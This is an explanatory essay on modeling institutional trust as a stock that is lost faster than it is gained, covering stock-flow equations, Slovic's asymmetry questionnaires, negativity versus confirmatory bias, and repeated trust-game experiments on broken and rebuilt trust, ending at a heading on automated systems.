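# Modeling trust in institutions as a stock that is lost faster than it is gained

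## Trust, confidence and what it means to call trust a stock

Institutional trust is trust in an organization or an office, such as a parliament, a court or a regulator, rather than in a particular person. Pollsters have asked about it for decades, and psychologists study how news changes it. Modelers who simulate governments or whole societies often model it as a quantity that builds up and drains away, and many assume that it drains faster than it builds up. *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) repeats a saying to that effect, that trust comes on foot and leaves on horseback.

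This assumption considerably affects a model's predictions. If trust falls quickly and returns slowly, one scandal can depress it for a decade, whereas if it falls and recovers at the same rate, good years make up for equally bad ones. The choice would also matter in any model of gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI systems take over people's work in those areas, because trust partly affects how readily people hand over decisions and how readily they take them back.

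### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Many later researchers have adopted a definition from the study of workplaces. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party", given an expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control the other party.

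People can cooperate without trust. An employee may work smoothly with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any harm, so the employee faces little risk. Predictability is not enough for trust either. If a boss always punishes people who bring her bad news, her employees keep it from her because they can predict how she will react.

Mayer and colleagues wrote about one individual trusting another, so applying their definition to a court or a ministry takes a further step. For this step, Eiser and White borrow the idea of "role-based trust", in which people trust the person in a post less than the system of expertise that keeps whoever holds the post behaving properly. This seems about right for a food regulator, since almost nobody could name its staff.

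Trustworthiness is how far a party deserves trust. Mayer and colleagues reduced a long list of proposed components to ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill within some domain, so a person might trust a central bank on inflation but not on housing. Benevolence is the wish to do good to the person trusting, apart from any profit motive. Integrity means keeping to principles that the person trusting finds acceptable, so consistency alone does not give integrity to a firm openly devoted to profit at any cost. The three can vary independently, and a perceived lack of any one can undermine trust.

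People respond to the trustworthiness they perceive, and an institution can deserve far more or far less trust than it gets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats a match between trust and trustworthiness as the ideal case, not the normal one. Some field evidence supports the role that Mayer and colleagues gave to perceptions. Mayer and Davis (1999), in *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management*, followed employees for 14 months and found that a more acceptable appraisal system raised their trust in top management, and that changes in perceived ability, benevolence and integrity accounted for the link. So trust can rise within months when people notice an improvement, at least inside an organization they see every day.

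People also differ in how trusting they are to begin with. Mayer and colleagues call this the propensity to trust and treat it as a stable trait that matters most before a person has any information about the other party. In a simulation, it would set the starting level of trust.

Reliance, by contrast, is the actual use of a party or dependence on it. *Data for sale*, an article on sharing health records with companies, says that to rely on someone to do a thing is to act as though they will do it. People often have no choice about relying on institutions. Someone who distrusts the water company still drinks from the tap. *Acceptable risk as a psychological judgment* says more generally that when others control a hazard, the people exposed to it must depend on employers, regulators and experts whatever they think of them. Reliance can therefore stay high while trust collapses, and a modeler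 who infers trust from usage figures will miss the collapse.

### Confidence

Timothy Earle and Michael Siegrist, who study how people perceive risk, distinguish trust from confidence in a way that matters for the equation below. In their model, people trust another party when they judge that it shares their values and intentions, and they base their confidence in it on experience, particularly its past performance. Both make people more willing to cooperate. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, a report for the European Food Safety Authority, adds that people often form this kind of trust in bodies they deal with only indirectly, such as regulators, and that in the model trust also affects confidence.

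Twyman, Harvey and Harries (2008), in *Trust in motives, trust in competence*, tested the distinction on 152 students. Each student estimated the yearly risk of death from activities such as scuba diving or mining, with advice from a government agency and a consumer organization. One adviser's figures had a standard deviation of 5 percent around the true value, and the other's had 20 percent. Each student also saw a photograph of each adviser and a short text in which the adviser either shared all of the student's stated values or opposed them all. Students relied more on the more accurate adviser and more on the like-minded one. The two effects did not interact, which is weak evidence against one feature of the model, that people forgive poor performance in those whose motives they trust. However, sixteen rounds of practice with a stranger's figures may be too few to test that feature well.

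The distinction between trust and confidence is harder to maintain outside the laboratory. Earle (2009), in *Trust, Confidence, and the 2008 Global Financial Crisis*, complained that most discussions of the crisis used the two words interchangeably, and applied the distinction to regulators, banks and the public in turn. Depositors may withdraw their money because they think their bank is incompetent or because they think it is cheating them, and different things would bring them back in each case. Other scholars define the terms differently. For the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, people have confidence when they never consider an alternative. Cvetkovich and Winter, in *Trust in Cooperative Risk Management*, class a good record, enforced laws and institutional accountability as "relational assurances", and reserve "trust" for judgments about character and motive. *How trust shapes individual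 resilience to natural hazards*, a systematic review, reports that many studies mix trust in ability with trust in intentions or do not specify which they mean. Survey figures on institutions usually mix the two as well.

In Earle and Siegrist's terms, an equation in which trust follows performance mostly describes confidence. If a regulator does its job well but turns out to have been taking gifts from the industry, its output has not worsened, yet people have good reason to trust it less. The model therefore needs to include perceived honesty and goodwill, either as part of "performance" or as a separate variable.

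### Stocks, flows and adjustment time

A stock is a quantity that persists over time and changes only through flows, which are the rates at which something enters or leaves it. The water in a tub is a stock, measured in liters, and the water running from the tap is a flow, measured in liters per minute. Population, debt and carbon dioxide in the atmosphere are stocks, while births, borrowing and emissions are flows. A stock's level depends on its past flows, so closing the tap does not empty the tub. The level also does not change instantly, because even a large flow needs some time to change it.

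To call trust a stock is to claim that it has these properties. The idea is not confined to simulation. *A system cybernetic approach to the dynamics of individual- and organizational-level trust* (2001) describes trust as a continuously evolving state of gathering information, processing it and receiving feedback. The simplest equation that treats trust this way is:

change in trust per year = (perceived performance − trust) / adjustment time

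Trust and performance here share a scale, say 0 to 100, and a performance of 60 means performance that would earn a trust of 60 if it lasted indefinitely. Trust moves toward that value, quickly while the gap is wide and more slowly as it narrows. The adjustment time is the time in which trust closes about 63 percent of the gap, provided performance holds still. (The odd number is 1 − 1/e, with e ≈ 2.718; after two adjustment times trust has closed 86 percent of the gap and after three, 95 percent.) If trust starts at T₀ and performance stays at P, then after t years, with an adjustment time of τ:

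trust = P + (T₀ − P) × e^(−t/τ)

*A Feedback Theory of Trust and Confidence in Government*, a paper in system dynamics (the branch of simulation that works with stocks and flows), treats attention, memory and expectations as part of how people form their perceptions.

Suppose trust and performance both start at 60. Performance drops to 30 for two years and then returns to 60, and the adjustment time is two years throughout. Trust initially falls at a rate of (60 − 30)/2 = 15 points a year. The decline slows as trust gets closer to 30, and after two years trust is at 30 + 30 × 0.368, or about 41.

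| Years since the drop | Performance over the preceding period | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 30 | 48 |
| 2 | 30 | 41 |
| 3 | 60 | 48.5 |
| 4 | 60 | 53 |
| 6 | 60 | 57 |

In the last column, trust falls 19 points in two years and regains only 12 in the next two, even though this equation treats gains and losses the same way. If performance had risen from 60 to 90 for two years, trust would have gained the same 19 points. Recovery is slower here because trust never fell as low as 30. Performance was 30 points below trust when the decline began, but only 19 points above it when the recovery began. A slow recovery in a trust series is therefore weak evidence that people lose trust faster than they gain it, unless one also knows how performance changed.

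### Four meanings of "lost faster than gained"

Most research has measured levels of trust, asking who is trusted and why. Eiser and White point out that far less deals with "marginal trust", the change in trust that new information brings about. They summarize the usual case for asymmetry as bad news being more attention-grabbing, more powerful and more readily available, and add that distrustful people avoid others. A modeler has to keep these claims separate because each belongs in a different part of the model.

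One claim is that a bad event affects trust more than an equally large good one. This is negativity bias, which Paul Slovic set out to measure in his 1993 study of news about a nuclear plant, the source of the term "trust asymmetry". Researchers can test the claim by showing people good and bad news of matched strength and recording how much each changes their trust. Matching the news is difficult because there is no natural unit for comparing a falsified safety record with years of honest ones.

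Whether trust adjusts downward faster than upward is a separate question, which concerns the adjustment time rather than the size of the event. If the adjustment time were shorter for falls, trust in the example would still move toward 30, but it would get closer to 30 in the two bad years and then recover at the old pace. Ratings of single news items cannot reveal this asymmetry. Detecting it requires repeated measurements of trust through a fall and a recovery, along with a separate measure of performance.

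People may react equally strongly to good and bad events but notice more of the bad ones. An accident is a distinct event that makes the news, while a day on which a power station runs safely hardly counts as an event. Eiser and White cite research suggesting that the media dwell on the negative, as well as a study that points the other way. Counts of the good and bad events that newspapers report and people remember hearing about can help test this explanation. An experiment that shows participants equal numbers of good and bad items cannot, because it removes any difference in how many of each they encounter.

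Finally, distrust may cut off the contact that could restore trust. Eiser and White cite Toshio Yamagishi's findings that people low in general trust tend to avoid others and so have fewer chances to learn anything good about them. This is a reinforcing feedback loop, in which a change leads to more of the same change, and it would make trust recover more slowly the lower it had fallen. One could test this by checking whether distrustful people do stay away, and whether trust recovers better among those who cannot. The strength of the loop probably varies a lot between institutions. People can stop reporting crimes to the police or reading official health advice, but they cannot easily stop dealing with the tax office.

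### Whether trust is stored at all

Modeling trust as a stock assumes that people carry a level of trust over time. The main doubt about this is that people may instead form a new judgment each time someone asks, based on whatever comes to mind, such as last night's news or the wording of the question. A survey series would then be a record of separate judgments, and it would look smooth because it averages over many respondents whose circumstances change slowly.

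The doubt has some support. Cvetkovich and Winter hold that trust works mainly through fast, intuitive processing that people find hard to put into words, and that a researcher's question can set off slower, explicit reasoning about it, so the question itself may affect the answer. In two postal surveys on the risks of mobile phones and of building on former industrial land, Eiser and White found high trust in friends and family as sources of information, though the phone respondents thought they knew more about the risks than their peers did. Eiser and White suspect that people were answering the easier question of whether they trust their friends in general. In the advice experiment, Twyman and colleagues found that students favored the better adviser more strongly in their use of the advice (about 0.6) than in their stated trust (0.56), on a scale where 0.5 means equal trust in both.

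In the equation, the extreme form of the doubt is an adjustment time of nearly zero. Trust would then have stayed at 30 throughout the two bad years and returned to 60 as soon as performance did. Evidence against the doubt would therefore be persistence, meaning trust that still reflects past performance after current performance has changed or can no longer be seen. The advice experiment found persistence, but only within a single session. In its second half, the students no longer learned the true risks, so they could not see who was performing well, and they kept favoring the adviser who had been more accurate before.

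In the best-known study over a longer period, Eiser and two colleagues happened to send out a survey on nuclear power shortly before the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, then wrote to the same people again afterwards. Opinion had moved modestly but reliably against nuclear power, and each person's answers after the accident were still highly predictable from their earlier ones. That stability is hard to explain if people form their opinions from the latest headlines. However, the survey measured attitudes to nuclear power, not trust in the people who ran it. Stable answers also don't require a stored quantity, since a person with a settled temperament and values could arrive at the same answer afresh each time.

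A stronger test would be whether a loss of trust persists. This could be checked by comparing two groups of similar people, only one of which lived through an institution's failure, after both have seen the same good performance for some years. If the first group still trusts the institution less, long after the failure has left the news, then the failure is still affecting trust, as it would if trust were a stock. The speed at which the difference fades gives an estimate of the adjustment time.

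A skeptic could reply that the first group remembers the failure and works out its low trust anew each time. That is possible, but then the memory is the stock, and the equation may still describe the result well enough for many purposes. The two accounts would differ on the effect of reminders. An anniversary documentary could revive remembered distrust in an evening without any change in the institution's performance, and a single stock that follows current performance cannot reproduce that.

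## Studies in which people rate the effect of good and bad news

Much of the evidence that trust falls more easily than it rises goes back to a questionnaire about an imaginary nuclear plant. Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, reported how 103 college students responded to 45 short news items about how managers ran the plant. The students rated whether each item would raise or lower their trust in the managers, and by how much, on a scale where the highest rating, 7, meant a very powerful effect. Some items came in opposite pairs, such as good and poor record keeping. Others, such as employees being drunk on the job, had no counterpart.

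Slovic reported that 50.0 percent of the students chose a 6 or a 7 for the news that people near the plant were in worse health than average, but only 18.3 percent did for the news that they were in better health than average. The most powerful good news was that a board of local citizens had the authority to shut the plant down, but only 38.4 percent gave it a 6 or a 7.

Counting only the extreme answers makes the gap look wider than it is. Mathew White and J. Richard Eiser later averaged all the answers in Slovic's data and reported that bad items lowered trust by an average of 4.73, while good items raised it by 3.07. The ratio is about 1.5 to 1, compared with 2.7 to 1 for the extreme answers on health. If ratings simply added up, three good items would roughly make up for two bad ones, a much smaller imbalance than the saying about foot and horseback suggests. The effects also varied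 a lot between items, with some good ones raising trust considerably and some bad ones hardly lowering it.

The health items are a poor test of bias, even though their wording is symmetrical. Poor health near a nuclear plant suggests that the plant may be making people ill, while good health there suggests very little about the plant, because nobody thinks that reactors improve health. Even a student who reasoned well would therefore have given the bad news more weight. Students' ratings of the citizen board may reflect a feeling of safety rather than greater trust in the managers, because a board that can close the plant gives residents control over it.

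### Slovic's four reasons

Slovic gave four reasons for the asymmetry, which belong in different parts of a model. One is that bad events such as accidents and lies are easier to notice, because good performance is often "fuzzy or indistinct". The questionnaire could not test this because every student read every item.

He also argued that bad events weigh more once people have noticed them. This negativity bias is the only one of his reasons that the ratings test at all directly.

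According to Slovic, people find sources of bad news more credible than sources of good news. Eiser and White cite an experiment by Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich in which people trusted a message that a food coloring was harmful more than a message that it was safe. People react less to news they doubt, so credibility also affects the weight of an event. A modeler who wanted to include credibility would have to track who delivers the news. A regulator that announces its own good results will probably persuade fewer people than an outside inspector who reports the same thing.

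Finally, Slovic argued that distrust perpetuates itself because it cuts off contact and affects how people interpret what they do learn. The second effect is confirmatory bias, the tendency to give more weight to information that fits what one already believes. This bias can also support trust. If it is strong, people who think well of an institution should respond more to good news about it than to bad.

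None of the four reasons concerns the adjustment time, although Slovic wrote that trust usually builds slowly and that a single mishap can destroy it "in an instant."

### Rare behavior and what it reveals

Slovic drew on an earlier study of how people judge individuals. Myron Rothbart and Bernadette Park (1986) took 150 words for traits and asked how many instances of behavior it would take to confirm that a person had each trait, or to show that the person did not have it after all. They concluded that favorable traits are "hard to acquire but easy to lose" and that unfavorable traits are the reverse. Only 10 or 11 people made each kind of judgment, according to *Perceived changes in trait attributions to others and the self* (Sanbonmatsu, Adams and White, 2022).

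Sanbonmatsu and colleagues attribute the pattern to how common each behavior is. Nearly everyone, including dishonest people, is honest much of the time, so an honest act reveals little about which kind of person someone is, while a lie reveals more because it is rarer. They asked students how often they had changed their minds about other people on 133 traits, and analyzed the answers of 49 students. The students reported giving up good impressions more often than bad ones, partly because people form more good impressions and so have more of them to lose. Similarly, if most institutions start out with fairly high trust, falls will outnumber rises for a while even when good and bad events have equally large effects.

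If bad behavior is informative because it is rare, the extra weight people give to bad news should depend on what they expect. Where most people expect officials to take bribes, they would learn little from another bribe, and an official who publicly refused one might make a strong impression.

Tausch, Kenworthy and Hewstone (2007), in *The confirmability and disconfirmability of trait concepts revisited*, extended Rothbart and Park's analysis and found a strong negativity effect for traits of warmth but a reduced effect, or none, for traits of competence. In a later paper, *You are fair, but I expect you to also behave unfairly*, participants thought a sincere person was more likely to leave something out than an insincere person was to tell the truth, but they saw no such imbalance between efficient and inefficient people. By analogy, an institution might lose a reputation for goodwill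 or honesty more easily than it regains one, while its reputation for competence might move about equally well in either direction.

Some risk researchers have argued nearly the opposite. *The Mechanism of Trust in Risk perception* (2013), a review of the debate, says that Timothy Earle, Siegrist, Cvetkovich and others criticized Slovic for not distinguishing trust from confidence. In their view, trust based on shared values is resilient and symmetric, while confidence is fragile because any event that falls short of a performance standard can destroy it. They think that most studies since Slovic's have measured confidence. Slovic's own list does not fit this distinction very well, since its bad items included falsified records, cover-ups and lies to the government, which reveal dishonesty more than incompetence.

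The two positions may partly be about different things, because sharing people's values is not the same as being honest with them. But a modeler who gives an institution separate variables for competence and integrity still has to decide which should be easier to lose. Research on traits suggests integrity, whereas the distinction between trust and confidence suggests competence.

### Single events and standing policies

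Slovic's list mixed single events, such as an accident at a plant in another state, with standing policies, such as the careful selection and training of employees. White and Eiser (2005), in *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*, sorted his items into the two types and compared their effects. They then ran a second study with new items written to separate events from policies more clearly. The averages below, from Eiser and White's working paper, show the size of the change in trust, regardless of its direction.

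| Items about a nuclear plant | Bad news | Good news | Bad divided by good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single events, Slovic's items (scale to 7) | 5.10 | 2.50 | 2.0 |
| Policies, Slovic's items (scale to 7) | 4.35 | 3.64 | 1.2 |
| Single events, new items (scale to 3) | 1.55 | 0.83 | 1.9 |
| Policies, new items (scale to 3) | 1.68 | 1.69 | 1.0 |

In both studies, a bad event had about twice the effect of a good one, while the effects of good and bad policies were much closer in size. The second study was small (the reported statistics imply about 36 respondents), but its agreement with the first is encouraging. Eiser and White suggest that good and bad policies are both rather indistinct, so bad policies don't stand out from good ones the way accidents and lies stand out from uneventful days. They also point out that a policy covers many occasions and so reveals more about how an institution usually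 behaves than a single event does.

If trust in a model responds to separate incidents, a ratio of about 2 is a reasonable starting point. If it responds to the general quality of an institution's conduct over a year, as in the simple equation for trust as a stock, the policy results are probably the closer match and the ratio should be nearer to 1. However, the respondents had to take every item as true, whereas a real plant that announces a careful training program still has to convince people that the program exists.

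### Negativity bias against confirmatory bias

Many people disliked nuclear power long before they read Slovic's items. Bad news about a nuclear plant could therefore affect them more than good news both because it was bad and because it fitted what they already thought. Separating these two effects requires studying people who don't already dislike nuclear power, or asking about an industry that people don't already dislike.

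Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002), in *New Information and Social Trust*, ran two surveys, one on nuclear power and one on the food supply, and found that both the type of news and people's initial trust affected how much they trusted the industry afterwards. People who distrusted the industry trusted it less than others did after both bad and good news. That could just mean that their trust started lower and stayed lower, so it is evidence that trust persists but not that people weigh news by how well it fits their beliefs. Another question in the nuclear survey provides better evidence of such weighing. Distrustful people rated bad news as more informative than good news, and as more informative than trusting people rated it.

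This doesn't fit well with the explanation based on rarity. If news carried more weight because it was surprising, bad news should have had little effect on people who already expected the worst from the nuclear industry. Distrustful people may dismiss good news as public relations, so that only bad news affects them. In that case, surprising behavior would still carry more weight, but only when people believed the report of it.

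White and Eiser wrote six good and six bad news items and presented them as being about either nuclear power or pharmaceuticals, which their respondents viewed less negatively. Bad news had the larger effect on trust for nuclear power, but according to the working paper, good news had the larger effect for pharmaceuticals. The published article makes the narrower claim that the asymmetry was weaker for pharmaceuticals and that good policies there had more effect than bad ones. The working paper adds that single bad events still outweighed single good ones in the pharmaceutical industry. So the reversal seems to come from the policies, and it does not show that good news of every kind outweighs bad news about a popular industry.

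The cause of the difference is also unclear. The working paper attributes it to people's prior attitudes, whereas the published article had predicted it from the lower risk of pharmaceuticals. The two industries differ in both respects, so comparing them cannot distinguish between the explanations. Eiser and White also describe research on food additives, which is somewhat more helpful. Among people who read about the same food colorings, bad news had the larger effect only on those who already had a negative attitude to them. For vitamins, which people like, good news tended to have the larger effect.

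Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Overall, bad events affected trust more than good ones. But British opinion leaned against the technology, so either a general tendency to give bad news more weight or a tendency to interpret news to fit existing beliefs could explain this result. People with clearly positive or negative beliefs did interpret events in line with those beliefs. The most useful test is among people in the middle, who had no firm view to confirm, and for them bad events still had more impact than good ones.

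Both biases therefore seem real, and confirmatory bias seems the stronger of the two among people who have made up their minds. Negativity bias may matter most for institutions that the public rarely thinks about, such as a statistics office or a standards agency, because most people have no settled opinion of them. This claim about institutions is an extrapolation from one survey about food.

Conchie and Burns (2008), in *Trust and risk communication in high-risk organisations*, found the two biases in sequence. They gave 393 student nurses information about how openly management communicated about risks at work. Open communication raised trust less than a lack of communication lowered it, as negativity bias predicts. When the nurses then received further news about risk, bad news lowered trust among those whose trust was already low, and good news raised it only among those whose trust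 was already high. Their stated intentions followed a similar but weaker pattern.

The two biases would produce quite different results in a simulation where everyone hears an even mix of good and bad news for some years. Negativity bias alone would lower everyone's trust. Confirmatory bias alone would raise trust among people who began with high trust and lower it among people who began with low trust, so the population would split while the average might barely change. A model with a single stock for the whole public cannot show this split. It would need at least two groups, each with its own level of trust.

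### Misses and false alarms

So far, this section has treated news as either good or bad, but many institutions make judgments under uncertainty and can be wrong in more than one way. In signal detection theory, a judgment about danger has four possible outcomes. A hit is a correct warning of danger, and an all clear is a correct judgment that there is none. A miss is a failure to notice a real danger, and a false alarm is a warning about a danger that does not exist.

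Eiser and White expected people to reward institutions for being right, for being cautious and for being open about what happened. In one experiment, respondents (about 64, judging by the statistics) rated eight events at a nuclear plant on a scale from −3 to +3. The events covered all four outcomes, each in one version where the managers were open about it and one where they were not.

Openness and caution both had large effects on trust. Trust rose by an average of 0.22 when the managers were open and fell by 0.80 when they were not. It rose by 0.37 after cautious judgments (hits and false alarms) and fell by about 1 after misses and all clears. (The working paper prints a fall of 1.96 for these, but its other averages imply roughly half that.) Correctness had little effect. Trust fell by an average of 0.19 after correct judgments and 0.39 after incorrect ones, a difference too small to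 be reliable.

The false alarms explain this odd result. When managers shut the plant down and warned local residents because of a warning system that turned out to be faulty, trust rose more than it did after a hit they disclosed. This may be because a hit also reveals a real danger at the plant. Even a false alarm that the managers kept from residents did not lower trust. Trust fell heavily only after a miss that they concealed. It fell much less when they admitted that they had wrongly ignored signs of corrosion in a tank, which then released toxic material. White and Eiser (2006), in *Marginal Trust in Risk Managers*, report the same general pattern in two experiments.

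*The Intuitive Detection Theorist (IDT) Model of Trust in Hazard Managers* (White and Johnson, 2010) combined three experiments and four surveys by two research teams. Three judgments mattered for trust: whether managers can tell safe situations from dangerous ones, whether they err on the side of caution, and whether they are open. Together these explained an average of 43 percent of the variance in trust. So the ability to tell safe from dangerous does count in the larger body of evidence. The interactions between the three judgments were weak and contradictory, so a modeler has little reason to add an extra penalty when managers both miss a danger and hide it, beyond the separate penalties for each.

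These results are a problem for any model that measures an institution's performance by its accuracy. A food agency that recalls a safe product has made an error, but the public may trust it more for it. However, the experiments covered only single events, and Eiser and White themselves use the boy who cried wolf to suggest that people may forgive one false alarm but not several in a row. The effect probably also depends on whom the mistake harms. A false alarm at a nuclear plant worries residents a little, whereas a police officer's false alarm may mean that he has shot an innocent person, which Eiser and White did not expect people to forgive in the same way.

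A further experiment in the series found spillover, meaning that part of a change in trust in one party carries over to others of its kind. Respondents rated their trust in doctors and other risk managers in general, read about particular decisions, and then gave the general ratings again. When a doctor wrongly judged a situation to be safe, trust in that doctor fell considerably, and trust in doctors in general fell somewhat. Eiser and White call these findings preliminary. If they hold, an institution can lose trust because of failures by others of its kind, and a model based only on the institution's own record will sometimes fail to explain a fall in trust.

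### Predicted reactions and measured ones

Slovic's students, and the people in the studies that copied his method, predicted how hypothetical news would affect their trust, but researchers did not observe any actual change in it. People may be poor judges of this, and a list of dozens of items encourages them to compare the items with one another, which they would never do when reading the news. In the Chernobyl survey, attitudes shifted only modestly after an accident far worse than most of the items on Slovic's list, which suggests that people may overestimate how much they would react.

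A recent experiment avoided this problem by measuring trust directly. For *Is Bad Always Stronger Than Good?*, Liang (2026) recruited 2,000 people in mainland China through an online survey platform in February 2023 and kept the 1,973 who passed an attention check. Liang preregistered the hypotheses and analysis, and randomly assigned each participant to read a good news story, a bad one or none. The good story was about a seller of fried dough sticks who changed his frying oil every day to protect his customers' health. The bad one was about a restaurant manager who had long used old oil, in breach of food safety rules. Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, whether most people in society can be trusted.

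Good news raised trust by 0.23 standard deviations and bad news lowered it by 0.43, compared with the group that read no story. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers varied.) Bad news had nearly twice the effect, close to the ratio for single events at a nuclear plant. The difference between the two effects was 0.20, with a standard error of 0.09, so the data are compatible with a difference anywhere from slightly above zero to about twice the estimate. Liang presents the result as robust, and its direction probably is, but its size is quite uncertain.

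Liang also tested whether culture changes the asymmetry. Before the news stories, some participants wrote about what they had in common with family or friends and about a sacrifice they had made for a group, while others wrote about how they differed and about something they had achieved alone. The exercise did not reliably change the effects of the stories. Liang suggests that it was too brief and weak to override long-standing values. In an unplanned analysis, participants with more collectivist values responded more to good news, but he measured those values after the exercise and the stories, so both may have influenced the answers.

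The experiment is stronger than the questionnaires because it compares randomly assigned groups, and it extends the evidence beyond the Western samples usual in this research. However, it measured generalized trust, meaning trust in people at large, rather than trust in institutions. A dishonest restaurant manager need not affect anyone's opinion of a court or even of the food regulator. The participants were also young (29 on average) and highly educated (82 percent had a degree), so the exact figures may not apply to the Chinese population as a whole.

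Like Slovic's questionnaire, Liang's experiment may have used good and bad news that were not equally strong. Liang treats his two stories as equivalent because they deal with the same topic in similar situations. But changing the oil daily is a modest courtesy, while serving food from old oil breaks the law and may make people ill. *The Mechanism of Trust in Risk perception* mentions "extremity bias" as one proposed explanation for Slovic's result. Under this bias, extreme information has more influence whether it is good or bad, so a list with more extreme bad items would produce the asymmetry without any special sensitivity to bad news. Researchers could make the comparison fairer by using numerical news. For example, they could tell some people that the share of inspections a plant passed had risen from 80 to 90 percent and others that it had fallen from 80 to 70. Even then, people might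 learn more from a fall than from an equal rise if they thought that plants rarely got worse.

The ratings do not measure how long an effect lasts. Suppose that two scandals each lower trust in a ministry by 10 points, and that the ministry then performs as well as it did before. If the adjustment time is six months after the first scandal and five years after the second, 1.4 points of the first loss and 8.2 points of the second will remain after a year. People who rated the two scandals on the day they broke would have given them the same score. A ratio of 2 to 1 between the ratings of bad and good events is therefore compatible with any recovery time from a few months to a decade.

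## Experiments in which trust is broken and rebuilt

To find out how long a loss of trust lasts, researchers have to damage someone's trust and then keep measuring it while the other party behaves well. Several laboratories have done this, some using games played for money and others using automated systems that work most of the time.

### The repeated trust game

In a trust game, one player receives money and decides whether to keep it or send it to a second player. The experimenter multiplies whatever the first player sends, and the second player decides how much to return. Both can gain, but the first player loses the money they sent if the second returns nothing. Sending money therefore comes close to trust as Mayer and colleagues defined it, and repeating the game with the same partner shows how trust changes with experience.

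Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and lies*, had 262 participants play seven rounds. In each round, a participant could keep $6 or pass it to a partner, which tripled it to $18. Participants thought the partner was another person, but the experimenters had scripted the partner's choices. The partner returned nothing in rounds 1 and 2 and $9 in every later round. Before each of the first two rounds, half of the participants also received a false message saying that the partner would return $12. Before round 3, some participants received a promise of $9 in every future round, some an apology, some both and some neither.

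The average earnings in the paper imply the following rates of passing among participants who received neither a promise nor an apology:

| | Rounds 1–2 (partner returns $0) | Rounds 3–6 (partner returns $9) | Estimated long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deception | 45% | 57% | 89% |
| Deception | 71% | 36% | 52% |

Without deception, trust rose well above its early level once the partner behaved well, despite two earlier betrayals. This is not quite a recovery, because the partner cheated from the first round, before any trust had built up.

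The lies in Schweitzer and colleagues' experiment worked at first, since deceived participants passed more often in the early rounds. In round 3, after both betrayals, the two groups were equally likely to pass. Deceived participants were then 15 percentage points less likely to pass in round 4, 30 points in round 5 and 36 points in round 6.

Schweitzer and colleagues described the recovery with a curve of the same form as the simple equation for trust as a stock:

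log odds of passing in round r = A − B × e^(−δ(r − 3))

The log odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of passing to the chance of not passing. A is the level that trust approaches, B is the distance it still has to go in round 3, and 1/δ is the adjustment time in rounds. For undeceived participants who received no message, the estimate of δ was 0.745, which gives an adjustment time of about 1.3 rounds. This estimate is imprecise. The standard error was 0.51, and values of δ within one standard error of the estimate give adjustment times from 0.8 to 4.3 rounds.

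The paper concludes that trust harmed by deception "never fully recovers", but four rounds of good behavior are too few to distinguish an incomplete recovery from a slow one with any confidence. The long-run figures come from extending the fitted curve, and the estimated long-run loss of 37 points has a standard error of 17. In the fitted model, deception mainly lowered the level that trust was heading for, with no clear effect on how fast trust moved toward it. A modeler could represent this by letting a discovered lie lower the target of the trust stock while leaving the adjustment time alone.

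Promises had a large but temporary effect on participants who had not been deceived. A promise raised passing in round 3 by 58 points, before the partner had done anything to deserve it. The advantage shrank to 7 points by round 6 and to nothing in the estimated long run, presumably because the partner's conduct had by then made the promise redundant. Among deceived participants, a promise had almost no effect in round 3. A simulation that runs for decades can probably ignore promises, but one that follows a government through the weeks after a scandal should include them and treat a government that has lied differently from one that has failed without lying.

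The apology alone made no reliable difference. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that it offered no explanation or compensation. They also note that participants in most earlier studies judged hypothetical offenders and had lost nothing themselves.

### Early and late breaches

Lount, Zhong and colleagues (2008), in *Getting Off on the Wrong Foot*, varied when the breach happened. They used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but a player who cooperates with a defector does badly. In two experiments, 138 and 108 undergraduates played against a computer program they believed was another person. The program defected on trials 1 and 2, on trials 6 and 7, on trials 11 and 12, or never. After any breach, it cooperated for 30 trials in a row.

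The experimenters told participants when ten trials remained. A player has less to gain from keeping the partner friendly as the end approaches, so Lount and colleagues treated cooperation in these last ten trials as a measure of trust.

| Program defected on | Cooperation in last ten trials, experiment 1 | Same, experiment 2 | Rated trustworthiness at the end, experiment 1 (scale to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
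| Trials 1 and 2 | 69% | 61% | 4.57 |
| Trials 6 and 7 | 77% | 82% | 5.19 |
| Trials 11 and 12 | 92% | 86% | 5.07 |
| No trial | 88% | 83% | 6.28 |

A breach at the start still reduced cooperation by about 20 points after more than 20 trials of faultless behavior, but a breach after ten good trials had no such effect. Cooperation generally levelled off within about five cooperative trials of the breach, at a lower level if the breach had come at the start.

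Participants who experienced the latest breach cooperated as much as those who experienced none, but they rated the program 1.2 points less trustworthy. Their reliance on the program had recovered without their trust, perhaps because cooperating benefited them whether or not they trusted it.

Choices on the last trial, when the partner could no longer retaliate, support this interpretation only weakly. In the first experiment, 62 percent cooperated when there had been no breach, compared with 49 percent when the breach came latest and 53 percent when it came earliest. Neither difference was reliable. Lount and colleagues found a small effect when they pooled both experiments and all three kinds of breach (z = 1.74), but it was significant at the usual threshold only in a one-sided test.

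The effect of timing is a problem for the simple stock equation. With an adjustment time of a few trials, the equation predicts that all the groups would reach the same level after 20 or more good trials. Participants seem to have given the opening trials extra weight, as people often do with first impressions. In the second experiment, their opinion of the partner just after the breach statistically accounted for the effect of timing, but their anger did not.

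An earlier prisoner's dilemma study by William Bottom and others, cited by Lount and colleagues, partly conflicts with this. A breach after 15 trials provoked stronger emotions and reduced cooperation more than one after five. The study did not test a breach at the very start, so breaches may do the most damage either before a relationship exists or after a long one has formed. No single experiment of this kind has measured the damage across the full range of timings.

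### Trust in automated systems, trial by trial

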